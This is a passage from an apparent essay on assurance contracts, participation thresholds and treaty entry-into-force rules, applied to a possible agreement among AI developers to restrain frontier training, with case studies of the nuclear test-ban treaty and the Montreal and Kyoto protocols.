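|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| 10 | 8 | 78% | 53% | 61% |
| 20 | 16 | 76% | 29% | 47% |
| 100 | 80 | 77% | 0.5% | 28% |

In the group of twenty, the bonus raises each actor's chance of signing only from 72% to 76%, but the group succeeds more than 1.5 times as often. When the expected number of signatures is close to the threshold, a few more make success much more likely.

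The bonus also weakens the group-size effect. In a very large group, an actor is almost never pivotal, so the first term of the rule disappears. The actor then weighs the bonus times the chance of failure against the cost times the chance of success. The chance of success therefore levels off at *r*/(*r* + *c*) instead of falling to zero. If the bonus is one fifth of the cost, the chance is 17%. The formula fits a case in Tabarrok's 1998 paper, in which a bonus roughly equal to the price gives a 50% chance of success in a large group whose members know only their own valuations.

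However, a large group would need a bonus of nine times the cost of restraint to have a 90% chance of success. Cason and Zubrickas's theory, which covers contributions of any size, guarantees success only if the total of possible bonuses does not exceed the net value of the project. In the group of a hundred, bonuses of nine times the cost would total almost six times that limit. Even with the modest bonus in the table, the sponsor would have to pay about 75 signers in roughly seven attempts out of ten.

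Group size has been studied much less in experiments than in theory. Cason and Zubrickas examined it in 2017 and found that people generally responded to bonuses as predicted, with some systematic deviations. Cason and colleagues used only groups of ten in the 2021 experiment, and defend that choice by citing research in which groups of ten found it as hard to provide a public good efficiently as groups of 40 or 100. For land sales, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues note in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* that theory predicts higher bargaining costs with more sellers, but that field evidence is scarce because outsiders rarely know what a plot is worth to its owner.

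Holdouts may also get too much of the blame when deals fail. *Who's holding out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2018) found that laboratory buyers and sellers lost 18.8% of the available surplus without competition or compulsory purchase powers. Much of the loss came from low offers by buyers rather than strategic refusals by sellers. A bonus makes accepting an offer more attractive, but an agreement on restraint may fail because its terms are poor for the parties that must sign it.

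### Who would pay for a bonus on restraint?

Suppose a year's slowdown would cost each of five AI companies $10 billion, success would be worth $20 billion to each, and four must sign. These figures are invented, but they match the first row of the table. A bonus of one fifth of the cost would be $2 billion per signer, so the sponsor would owe $6 billion if only three companies signed. In the symmetric equilibrium, the bonus would raise the chance of success from 74% to 76%, and the sponsor would expect to pay about $1.3 billion. The bonus might be better value if the companies would otherwise all refuse, a possibility those percentages leave out.

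A crowdfunding sponsor can cover its losses on failed campaigns with profits from successful ones, but a sponsor of restraint collects nothing when the agreement succeeds, so the money must come from someone who values the result. Liu and colleagues suggest a patron, like a donor who offers matching funds, or a government subsidy paid only if the effort fails. A government could conceivably make such an offer to companies. For an agreement among major states, the obvious sponsors are the states that would have to sign it.

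Tabarrok's own claims are narrower. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, he writes that the mechanism can produce "some types of public goods privately." He suggests in his Cato Unbound essay that bridges and harbours may be among them, but allows that fleets and armies may need different institutions. At the Foresight seminar, he named neighbourhood improvements as a promising use.

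Private information makes the sponsor's position worse. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, another LessWrong post, expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. A sponsor of restraint would similarly have to guess which companies or states preferred a joint slowdown to carrying on. If the contract required unanimity and one of them preferred to carry on, the sponsor would owe all the others a bonus. The reluctant party could then demand a payment from the sponsor for signing, up to the total of those bonuses. A participant in the seminar thought that under unanimity the bonus made success only slightly more likely and was hardly an improvement, given what the sponsor pays when the contract fails.

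On the other hand, Cason and Tabarrok argue that investors can take the offer of a bonus as a sign of quality, because entrepreneurs with strong projects are less likely to have to pay it and so more likely to offer it. A sponsor with inside knowledge of the parties' intentions might likewise reassure them by offering one.

### Signing for the money

The bonus is meant to persuade actors who would gain from joint restraint to sign even if they fear that nobody else will. But it can also attract actors who would lose more from restraint than they gain. In Tabarrok's model, if all the actors are like this, exactly *k* − 1 of them sign, so the contract fails by one signature and the signers collect their bonuses. A sponsor would make them this offer only if it had misjudged their payoffs.

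In a mixed group, people who sign for the bonus could also bring into force a contract that many members did not want. When a seminar participant raised the problem of bad projects, Tabarrok agreed that people who join for the bonus might force others to pay for something they oppose, and said researchers should study this problem.

Weak enforcement adds a further risk, because a company that expects to get away with cheating can sign, collect the bonus if the contract fails, and secretly break the contract if it takes effect. The bonus makes signing insincerely more profitable, so it should be offered only once there is a reliable way to catch cheats.

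### Replacing the escrow account

A crowdfunding platform can enforce pledges by collecting contributors' money, and in the 2021 experiment nobody could withdraw a pledge. Developers that promise not to train AI models for a year can't hand over their restraint in advance, so the closest substitute is probably a bond, meaning money or another asset that a signer hands over and forfeits if it breaks its promise. To deter cheating, the bond must be worth more than the cost of restraint divided by the chance of getting caught. If restraint costs $10 billion and inspectors would catch half of all cheats, each signer would have to deposit more than $20 billion. Somebody would also have to hold the deposits and decide whether a signer had broken its promise.

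The sponsor's promise needs backing too. To answer the worry that sponsors will refuse to pay, Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract and says they would pay for the same reason that lotteries pay out prizes. His answer is reasonable for a company that a court can force to pay, but much less so for a government that has promised money to its rivals.

In a small field trial, Liu and colleagues asked people to contribute money towards delaying the harvest of a ten-acre hayfield so that grassland birds could nest there. The effects of the assurance payment were encouraging, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The trial avoided the escrow problem because the signers promised money and someone else held off harvesting. An agreement among AI companies could copy this arrangement only if those who wanted the slowdown paid the companies to accept it.

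A refund bonus also requires a deadline. When the seminar turned to contracts for whistleblowers, who would come forward only if enough others did, Tabarrok pointed out that such a contract has no point at which to declare failure and pay the bonuses. Another speaker, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suggested setting a timer. A treaty that stays open for signature indefinitely has the same problem, since the missing members could always join later. With a deadline, the sponsor knows when it must pay, but the parties may have to start again if the last signature arrives late.

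## Choosing the threshold, and why large groups can still fail

States negotiating a treaty rarely have a sponsor to pay them a refund bonus, so they rely mainly on the threshold. A low threshold encourages free riding, but a high one lets a few refusals stop the treaty. Economists who study environmental agreements also worry that countries might not stick to a high threshold once one of them has refused.

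### Which coalitions hold together

No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied such treaties with two models and reached pessimistic conclusions with both. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) contains a version simple enough to work through by hand.

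In this version, the benefit grows with each country that restrains. Each such country gives up *c* and adds *d* to the benefit of every country, including itself. A country that restrains alone loses, because *c* is greater than *d*, but all *n* countries gain if they all restrain. The countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to restrain, and Barrett assumes that they keep their word. A group of *m* signatories gains from restraint only if *m* × *d* is greater than *c*. The stable number of signatories is therefore the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*.

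Suppose there are five countries, *c* is 4 and *d* is 3. Since *c*/*d* is 1.33, two countries sign. Each gets 6 − 4 = 2, while each of the three outsiders gets 6. If one signatory left, the other would stop restraining rather than lose 1 on its own, so the country that left would fall from 2 to 0. If an outsider joined, it would get 9 − 4 = 5, less than the 6 it had. Signing is therefore a game of chicken, in which each country would rather two others signed but would sign itself if only one other did. No country gains by changing its decision, although each would get 11 if all five restrained.

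The stable coalition is smallest where cooperation matters most. With ten countries and a cost of 10, the formula gives:

| Benefit each restrainer adds (*d*) | Stable number of signatories | Gain per country if all ten restrain | Average gain with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

When each country's restraint does a lot of good, a few countries gain by continuing without the rest, so the rest can leave without ending the cooperation. When restraint does only slightly more good than it costs, everyone has to take part for anyone to gain, so the cooperation ends if any country leaves. Barrett concludes that the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it.

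In the formula, the stable number of signatories depends on *c* and *d* but not on the group size *n*, so if four countries out of ten would sign, only four out of 200 would. The coalition's share of the possible gain equals its share of the group, which is 40% in the first case and 2% in the second.

### Would countries keep to a higher minimum?

The obvious solution seems to be a unanimous assurance contract, under which the five countries hold back only if all five sign. A country that refused would then get 0 instead of 11.

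Barrett objects that the threat is not credible. If one country refuses, the other four can abandon the rule and restrain anyway, which gives each of them 12 − 4 = 8 instead of nothing. The country that refused would then get 12, more than the 11 it would get as a member. A country that foresees this will refuse. A minimum above the stable number therefore works only if the members can bind themselves not to lower it later.

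Other economists assume that they can. Black, Levi and de Meza proposed a minimum for greenhouse gas agreements in *Creating a Good Atmosphere* (1993). Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries that are tempted to free ride would agree to such a rule. In their three-stage model, countries set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies, such as how much to emit.

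If the minimum is fixed once chosen, any number from two to five is stable in the example, because every signatory is pivotal when exactly that many sign. The payoffs are:

| Minimum | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 11 | no outsiders | 11 |

A country that does not know whether it will be inside or outside the coalition prefers a minimum of five, because that gives the highest average payoff. But a country confident of being the only outsider prefers four, since it would get 12 rather than 11. Carraro and colleagues find that a partial coalition can form this way, and that the minimum keeps its members from leaving. Countries that never intend to sign still have a reason to support the rule, because it makes the others hold back.

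Inequality between countries makes it easier for one of them to stay out while the others join. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power over the rule may be able to get one that lets it free ride. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership minimums, which makes sense if they do not expect to be excused from joining.

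Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum-participation clauses require. If the clause made every member pivotal, as it does in these models, membership would stop at the minimum. Barrett suggests that the clause more often helps countries coordinate than deters free riders.

### An experiment in which players chose the minimum

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let laboratory groups set their own threshold. They divided 72 people into groups of six, which stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points and could keep them or put them all into a shared project. Each contribution earned every group member an average of 4.5 points, whether or not that member had contributed.

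Players first voted on how many of them had to join before anyone would pay. They could watch one another's votes change for a minute, and the most popular number won. They then had another minute to make a final choice to join or opt out, while a running count showed the others' choices. If enough players joined, those who had joined paid. Otherwise nobody did.

In half of the groups every contribution was worthwhile, so the best outcome was for all six to join and earn 27 points each. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing. The best outcome there was for three players to join and earn an average of 13.5 each, while the three free riders earned 23.5. The results were very different:

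| | Best if all six join | Best if only three join |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the efficient minimum | 72% | 49% |
| Success rate once it had chosen that minimum | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds in which a coalition of any size formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Share of the possible gain that groups achieved | 80% | 32% |

The groups that needed only three members failed mainly because players refused to be among the three. Coalitions collapsed 31 times after a group had adopted a minimum of three, and in 18 of those cases the player who blocked the coalition had voted for that minimum. A player who blocked earned 10 points, when joining would typically have earned them 13.5.

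McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. A player who completes the coalition gains 3.5 points but falls 10 points behind three of the other five players, an average gap of 6 points across all five. Someone who minds each point of that gap as much as losing 0.6 points will refuse. The same person may still vote for a minimum of three, hoping to be one of the free riders. Other players avoided the problem by demanding that everyone join. In about a quarter of the rounds in which three contributions were enough, groups adopted a minimum of six, wasting three contributions so that nobody could free-ride.

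Because the groups stayed together, a player might also have blocked a coalition to teach the others a lesson for the next round. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the researchers still saw deliberate blocking when they later reshuffled the groups between rounds. Competing companies may well have a stronger motive to block than students in the laboratory, because a company that falls behind a rival can lose customers and investors, while a student who falls 10 points behind a stranger is only annoyed.

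In an experiment reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that few players joined a coalition that obliged its members to take full account of one another's interests. In another experiment, McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) found that requiring everyone to join significantly raised contributions. When a coalition does not need everyone, theory predicts that players will rush to opt out first, so that the coalition cannot form without each of the others. McEvoy's experiment in *Not It* found that players came closer to this prediction when free riding paid better.

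### A veto for every member

The experiment favours a threshold that includes everyone, but its groups had only six members, all of whom stood to gain. In a larger and more varied group, somebody may refuse because of a change of government, a grievance or an honest belief that the agreement is a mistake. Suppose each actor refuses with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them join is then:

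| Actors | Everyone must join | One may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 44 | 10% | 35% |

For a group of 44 to have a 90% chance of unanimity, each member's chance of refusing would have to be below 0.25%. Allowing up to four members to refuse raises the chance of success from 10% to 93%. But this makes the four excused places desirable, and members may compete for them.

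The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in September 1996, can enter into force only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. India, one of the 44, objected to making the treaty depend on its consent and blocked agreement at the negotiating conference in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 without changing the ratification requirement.

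By 2012, 36 of the 44 listed states had ratified, which would have met a threshold of four fifths. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. At the end of 2025 the treaty had 178 ratifications but was still not in force, because nine of the listed states had no ratification in force. Six of them (the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel) had signed the treaty, and the other three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) had not.

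Restraint has nevertheless been widespread. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. From the treaty's opening until the end of 2025, only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017, declared tests. Russia had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both continued to hold back under national moratoriums. The treaty's preparatory organisation also built most of its planned network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests.

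The treaty may be only partly responsible for this restraint. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it lost relatively little by stopping. The moratoriums are also easier to abandon than a treaty in force. Russia has said that it would test if the United States did, and in October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered testing on an equal basis with other countries. Accusations of small secret tests are hard to settle because members have no right to inspect a suspected site until the treaty enters into force. Without the missing ratifications, members lack legal certainty and inspections, but the major powers have not yet returned to open testing.

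The case also shows the limits of the arithmetic, which treats refusals as independent. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and many diplomats expect China to wait for the United States. If all refusals came from a single shared cause with a 5% chance of occurring, unanimity would succeed 95% of the time, whatever the size of the group. Linked decisions can make unanimity more likely, but one refusal can then lead to several others.

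### Staying away from the bargain

Bargaining may not solve these problems. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this overlooks an earlier choice. If bargaining is voluntary, each person must first decide whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain with one another.

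Their argument leads to a simple game in which a project is worth *b* to each of *n* actors and has a total cost of *C*, which the participants share equally. The threshold *k* is the smallest number of participants for whom the project is worth its cost. If at least *k* actors join, they bargain efficiently and carry it out. Otherwise they do nothing and lose nothing, so nobody has to fear acting alone, and the only obstacle is the wish to free ride.

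An actor that turns up gains *b* if it is pivotal, but pays a share of the cost whenever the project goes ahead. Suppose all actors turn up with the same probability. Each is then willing to randomise only if

P(exactly *k* turn up) / P(at least *k* turn up) = *C*/(*k* × *b*).

The right side has to be close to 1 when *k* is large, because *k* − 1 participants would not have been enough to make the project pay. With a threshold of ten, it is at least 0.9, so at least nine tenths of all successes must involve exactly ten people. That can happen only if people turn up so rarely that even ten is a fluke. If two thirds of the actors are needed and the cost is half a share below what *k* participants would be willing to pay, the results are:

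| Actors (*n*) | Participants needed (*k*) | Chance that a given actor turns up | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 4% |
| 12 | 8 | 13% | 0.002% |

The group-size effect is severe because the participants, like Barrett's four countries, go ahead whenever they gain by doing so. An actor can therefore stay away and rely on the others not to wait for it. The participants could prevent this by binding themselves to do nothing until all *n* had joined.

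The game also has efficient equilibria, such as one in which exactly *k* actors turn up and everyone knows which ones. Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but conclude that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. They propose a form of coercion as a solution.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two replies from the theorem's defenders. One is that the theorem assumes clear property rights, which do not exist if nobody can exclude free riders. The other is that it is unclear why the players cannot settle on one of the efficient equilibria. Ellingsen and Paltseva try to answer both with an example in which free riders can be excluded and there is no efficient equilibrium in which players make definite choices rather than randomize. Two families on an island want an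 electricity cable. A good one costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8. But one family can refuse to discuss the purchase and negotiate for access later. The other then buys the poor cable and sells access for 10, so the buyer gains 5 and the family that refused gains 10.

The example depends on a contestable idea of what "voluntary" means. The family that stays away must be able to ignore every offer for as long as it likes, which Ellingsen and Paltseva consider uncontroversial. It must also be unable to make an early offer of its own, which they admit is more debatable. In their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they model negotiation more fully and find that bargains between two players are efficient after all. When there are more than two players and participation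 is voluntary, some situations still have only inefficient outcomes.

Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's game. Groups fell short of full efficiency, as predicted, but voluntary participation did less damage than the theory implies, particularly in larger groups. The results for the volunteer's dilemma are similar.

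### When nobody knows how reluctant the others are

In Dixit and Olson's game, everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, drop that assumption. In their model, a project goes ahead only if every member of the group agrees, and members may pay one another. Each member alone knows how much it would gain or lose, and these values are independent. They prove, under mild further conditions, that the chance of the group agreeing to an efficient project falls to zero as the group grows.

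Suppose a joint slowdown by 100 companies would benefit 80 of them by $10 million each and cost each of the others $20 million. The net gain would be $400 million, and the 80 winners could compensate the losers by paying $5 million each. But nobody can tell the winners from the losers. A winner that claims to be a loser would receive $20 million instead of paying $5 million, and in a group of 100 its claim is unlikely to affect whether the deal goes ahead.

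Companies would be tempted to pose as losers unless the group treated them all almost identically, whatever they claimed. But the losers would refuse the deal unless they received $20 million, so every company would have to receive about that much, and none would be left to pay. The deal therefore fails, even though most companies want it and could afford to pay the rest enough to accept it.

Only the fear of sinking the deal discourages members from exaggerating their reluctance. That fear weakens as the group grows, because one member's influence on a collective decision shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total a group can collect by relying on this fear therefore grows only with √*n*, while the compensation it needs grows in proportion to *n*, so a large enough group can't collect enough. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient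 answer, but the chance of reaching it still goes to zero as the group grows.

Whether a large group succeeds depends on how many members must act. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study a group in which each member's cost of acting is private and success requires a set number to act. Without any organisation, a large group of *n* members is almost certain to succeed if that threshold grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), and certain to fail beyond some size if it grows faster. As a rough guide, if the group becomes a thousand times larger, the threshold can become somewhat less than a hundred times larger. A threshold set as a fixed share of the membership would become a thousand times larger too, so a large enough group would fail to reach it.

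They also examine a simple organisation that asks members whether they are willing to act. If too few volunteer, it calls on nobody. If enough volunteer, it picks exactly the required number at random, so each person picked knows that refusing would ruin the effort. This does not change the outcome in an infinitely large group, but it helps considerably in groups of up to several thousand.

Selecting people at random without asking for volunteers would need coercion. In their example, an event needs three out of ten people to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each person, and each values their own afternoon at between 0 and 1. Everyone would accept a three-in-ten risk of having to help, because their expected loss is at most 0.3, which is less than the event is worth to them. But a person whose afternoon is worth more than 0.5 will refuse once picked, unless somebody can enforce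 the draw.

### What changes with a handful of AI developers

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem concerns very large groups, so it has little bearing on five or six companies. With so few, a company that exaggerates its reluctance runs a real risk of preventing the agreement. The theorem also assumes that values are independent, which is doubtful here because developers see much of the same evidence about how dangerous their models are. The others' reports therefore provide a rough check on each company's claims, though its private beliefs about how far ahead it is may be harder to check.

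Small numbers offer less protection against Dixit and Olson's problem, which is already serious with six actors. How close the threshold is to the full group matters more. If a slowdown is worthwhile for any four of five companies, and the cost is again half a share below what four would be willing to pay, the formula gives only a 10% chance that enough turn up. If it is worthwhile only when all five take part, no company can free ride, but each has a veto. If each has a 5% chance of refusing, all five agree 77% of the time.

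Companies also differ from states in that a government can compel them. A law could supply the coercion that Dixit and Olson recommend, at least for companies in the same country. Barrett warns against applying his theory carelessly to firms. If firms can legally cooperate, courts can enforce their agreement, so it does not have to be self-enforcing. If cooperation is illegal, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes the assumption that they would renegotiate a failed agreement less convincing.

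If the game is repeated, members can answer a refusal in one round by suspending their own restraint in the next. Standard results on repeated games show that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of sufficiently patient players. Barrett accepts this for players who cannot renegotiate. If they can, the punishers must also prefer carrying out the punishment to cancelling it. In the example with five countries, the other four would get 3 each while the offender made amends by restraining alone, but 11 each if they forgave it and resumed full cooperation. They would forgive it, so the threat is not credible. With renegotiation, repetition therefore supports full cooperation among no more than two countries, the same number as in the one-off treaty.

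Repeated rounds may still help in ways that Barrett's model leaves out. A company that refuses a year-long pause because it distrusts its rivals might accept a month-long one and learn whether they keep their word, though each new round is also another opportunity to refuse.

A weighted threshold addresses the veto problem. An agreement could take effect when developers with, for example, 90% of the computing power used for frontier training have joined, however many companies that is. A small developer could not block it, and the parties could not meet the threshold by signing up companies that do little frontier training. Each of the largest developers would keep its veto, because the others could not reach 90% without it. A threshold weighted towards the five recognised nuclear powers would not have brought the test-ban treaty into force. Britain and France ratified it in 1998, but the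 United States, China and Russia are among the nine states whose ratification is missing.

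## Entry-into-force thresholds in the Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Two environmental treaties have already used weighted thresholds, each paired with a minimum number of members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Both entered into force, but Montreal's members phased out CFCs while Kyoto's made little difference to global emissions. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough test of how much a threshold contributes to restraint.

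### A count and a share

*Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol, published online by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets the conditions for entry into force. The protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together represented "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption of the controlled substances." Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, also had to be in force. If these conditions were met after that date, the protocol would enter into force 90 days later. A ratification by a regional body such as the European Economic Community (EEC) did not count in addition to those of its member states.

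Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol sets the conditions for its entry into force. According to the introduction to a copy of the protocol from MCTIC, Brazil's science ministry, at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would take effect 90 days later.

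With only a count, a treaty could enter into force without the states that matter most. Kyoto set no emission limits for developing countries, so 55 of them could have brought it into force, and the first industrialised country to join would have been the only one bound by limits. The share requirement prevents this. But with only a share requirement, two or three large states could bring into force a treaty meant for the whole world. Requiring a minimum count as well means more states must join, which gives the treaty more legitimacy and leaves fewer places for production to move to.

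The required share also determines which states have a veto. If ratifiers must cover a share *s*, any state with more than 1 − *s* can block the treaty by itself. The cutoff is one third under Montreal's rule and 45% under Kyoto's.

Governments argued over the entry-into-force threshold until the last days before Montreal. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol*, which lawyers prepared in July 1987, provisionally required nine ratifications and 60% of world production. In September the United States proposed a rule that would have given a potential veto to any country making at least 10% of the world's CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. American officials wanted to protect their companies from competitors in countries that stayed outside the treaty. An official of the Environmental Protection Agency thought the veto was more symbolic than real,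 because the United States expected every major country to join. The Soviet Union supported the idea, while Canada, France and several others opposed it. New Zealand's chief delegate compared it to allotting votes on whaling according to the size of each country's catch.

The final text raised the share only from 60% to two thirds and based it on consumption instead of production. The American proposal would have given each signatory more assurance that its rivals were bound, but it would also have given Japan and the Soviet Union a veto.

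### Montreal's fifteen months

Twenty-three states and the EEC signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to Gallagher's article in the *Houston Journal of International Law*. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its entry-into-force rule allowed.

The clause probably helped, because a government that ratified early knew that its companies would face no limits under the treaty until countries with two thirds of the market faced them as well. But the history of the Vienna Convention suggests that something else determined how quickly governments ratified. That treaty needed only 20 ratifications, with no required share of the market, and committed its members to no specific cuts, yet it took three and a half years to enter into force, from March 1985 to September 1988. The Montreal Protocol required far more of its members and took less than half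 as long. By 1987, as Gallagher describes, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public, and manufacturers had accepted that they could no longer hold off controls.

The negotiators also removed an incentive to ratify late. The July draft counted every deadline from entry into force, so states could have postponed the cuts by delaying ratification. The final text set fixed dates for the main cuts, requiring consumption to fall to 20% below its 1986 level by mid-1994 and 50% below it by mid-1999. Gallagher sees these dates as a way to encourage early ratification.

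### How Russia became pivotal to Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol opened for signature in March 1998. Three years later, President George W. Bush withdrew American support. The United States had produced 36% of the relevant emissions in 1990, the Sun Journal reported, and Russia 17%, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The arithmetic was then simple:

| Industrialised countries that ratify | Share of the group's 1990 emissions | Enough for the 55% rule? |
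|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 64% | Yes |
| All except Russia | 83% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Russia | 47% | No |

When governments agreed the rule, no single state had a veto, because even the United States had less than 45% of the emissions counted. After it left, the protocol could lose only nine more percentage points and still take effect, and Russia had nearly twice that. A threshold that no single state can block may therefore give another state a veto once one has refused. According to International Coal News' *Kyoto one step closer with Russian tick*, 126 countries already backed the protocol when Russia's lower house voted for it in 2004, more than twice the number required.

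In the payoff table, a pivotal actor should sign at once because it gains *b* − *c*. Russia had even less reason to hesitate, since the protocol required no sacrifice from it. Its limit equalled its 1990 emissions, but its economy had since collapsed and restructured. In 2005, its emissions were still 29% below their 1990 level (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Russia could sell the unused allowances, which critics called "hot air," to countries that exceeded their own limits.

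The payoff table leaves out the concessions others will make to get a pivotal actor to sign. President Vladimir Putin endorsed the Kyoto Protocol several times without letting parliament vote on it. The environmental group Bellona reported that in May 2004 he agreed to secure ratification in exchange for the European Union's support for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO). European countries had made significant concessions in the trade talks to win his support, according to another Bellona report. Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol* adds that the EU had hinted at visa-free travel for Russians.

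The hot air was already part of the 1997 deal, so Russia's new position can explain only the later concessions. These may have been worth less than they seemed, since Russia did not join the WTO until 2012. Bargaining was probably not the only reason for the delay. Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, led a campaign inside the Kremlin against ratification. In 2003 Russian leaders dismissed the protocol as too costly, and officials did not start to praise the money it might bring in until 2004, according to DW's *Russia Ratifies Kyoto Protocol*.

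Canada and Japan, like Russia, exploited the American departure. Barrett reports that both worried about losing industry to countries without limits, and insisted on more generous credit for "sinks," such as forests that absorb carbon, before they would ratify. Together they had produced about 12% of the group's 1990 emissions, enough to block the treaty if both refused. Russia's demands mostly concerned trade, but the concession to Canada and Japan weakened the emissions limits themselves, because every extra credit for a forest allowed more emissions from factories and cars.

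Russia submitted its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kyoto Protocol will enter into force February 16, 2005*. This was almost seven years after the protocol had opened for signature and more than three years after the American withdrawal. The text of the protocol, in a copy from the Parliament of Australia, required each industrialised party to have made "demonstrable progress" towards its target by 2005, the same year the treaty became binding.

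### What Kyoto's threshold left undone

Meeting the Kyoto threshold did not make the members keep their promises. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. Canada later withdrew from the protocol, and Japan declined to join the second round of cuts. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions rose by 32% between 1988 and 2004, according to Barrett.

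One problem was that the emissions threshold counted how much each ratifier had emitted in 1990, regardless of the cut it had promised. Russia's 17% share therefore helped bring the treaty into force even though Russia did not have to cut its emissions. A country over its limit could comply by buying Russia's spare allowances, and global emissions might then be no lower than they would have been without the treaty.

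The treaty also had no effective penalty. Its members agreed in 2001 that any country exceeding its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but they never adopted the amendment that would have made this binding. Barrett argues that the penalty would have failed anyway, because each country negotiates its own limit for the next period and could demand one loose enough to offset the penalty. A country could also refuse to join the next round.

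Kyoto's threshold also allowed free riding, like an assurance contract that does not need every signature. The protocol asked industrialised countries for an average cut of only about 5%, yet the United States, the largest of them, never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

### Why ozone was different

The Montreal Protocol deals with free riders by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The July 1987 draft already contained such a ban, with a temporary exemption for non-members that could show they were fully meeting the treaty's limits.

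Barrett's argument about the trade ban can be restated using the payoff table. The ban changes the bottom row, in which enough others already restrain, whereas an assurance contract changes only the top row. A country that stays outside loses trade worth *t*, so it gets *b* − *t* instead of *b*, while a member gets *b* − *c*. Joining is then better whenever *t* is greater than *c*.

The value of *t* also grows with the membership, because each new member closes another market to outsiders. In the coalition models of the previous section, a country has no reason to join once enough others have, but under a trade ban its reason to join becomes stronger as others join. Every country therefore prefers to stay out until membership reaches a certain level, after which every country prefers to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the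 shrinking market for refrigerants all but forced countries to join once a critical mass had joined.

Barrett also thinks this threat was credible, unlike the threat to abandon a treaty if one country refuses. A member that shuts out CFC products from non-members protects its own manufacturers, which might otherwise lose business to factories abroad. According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough.

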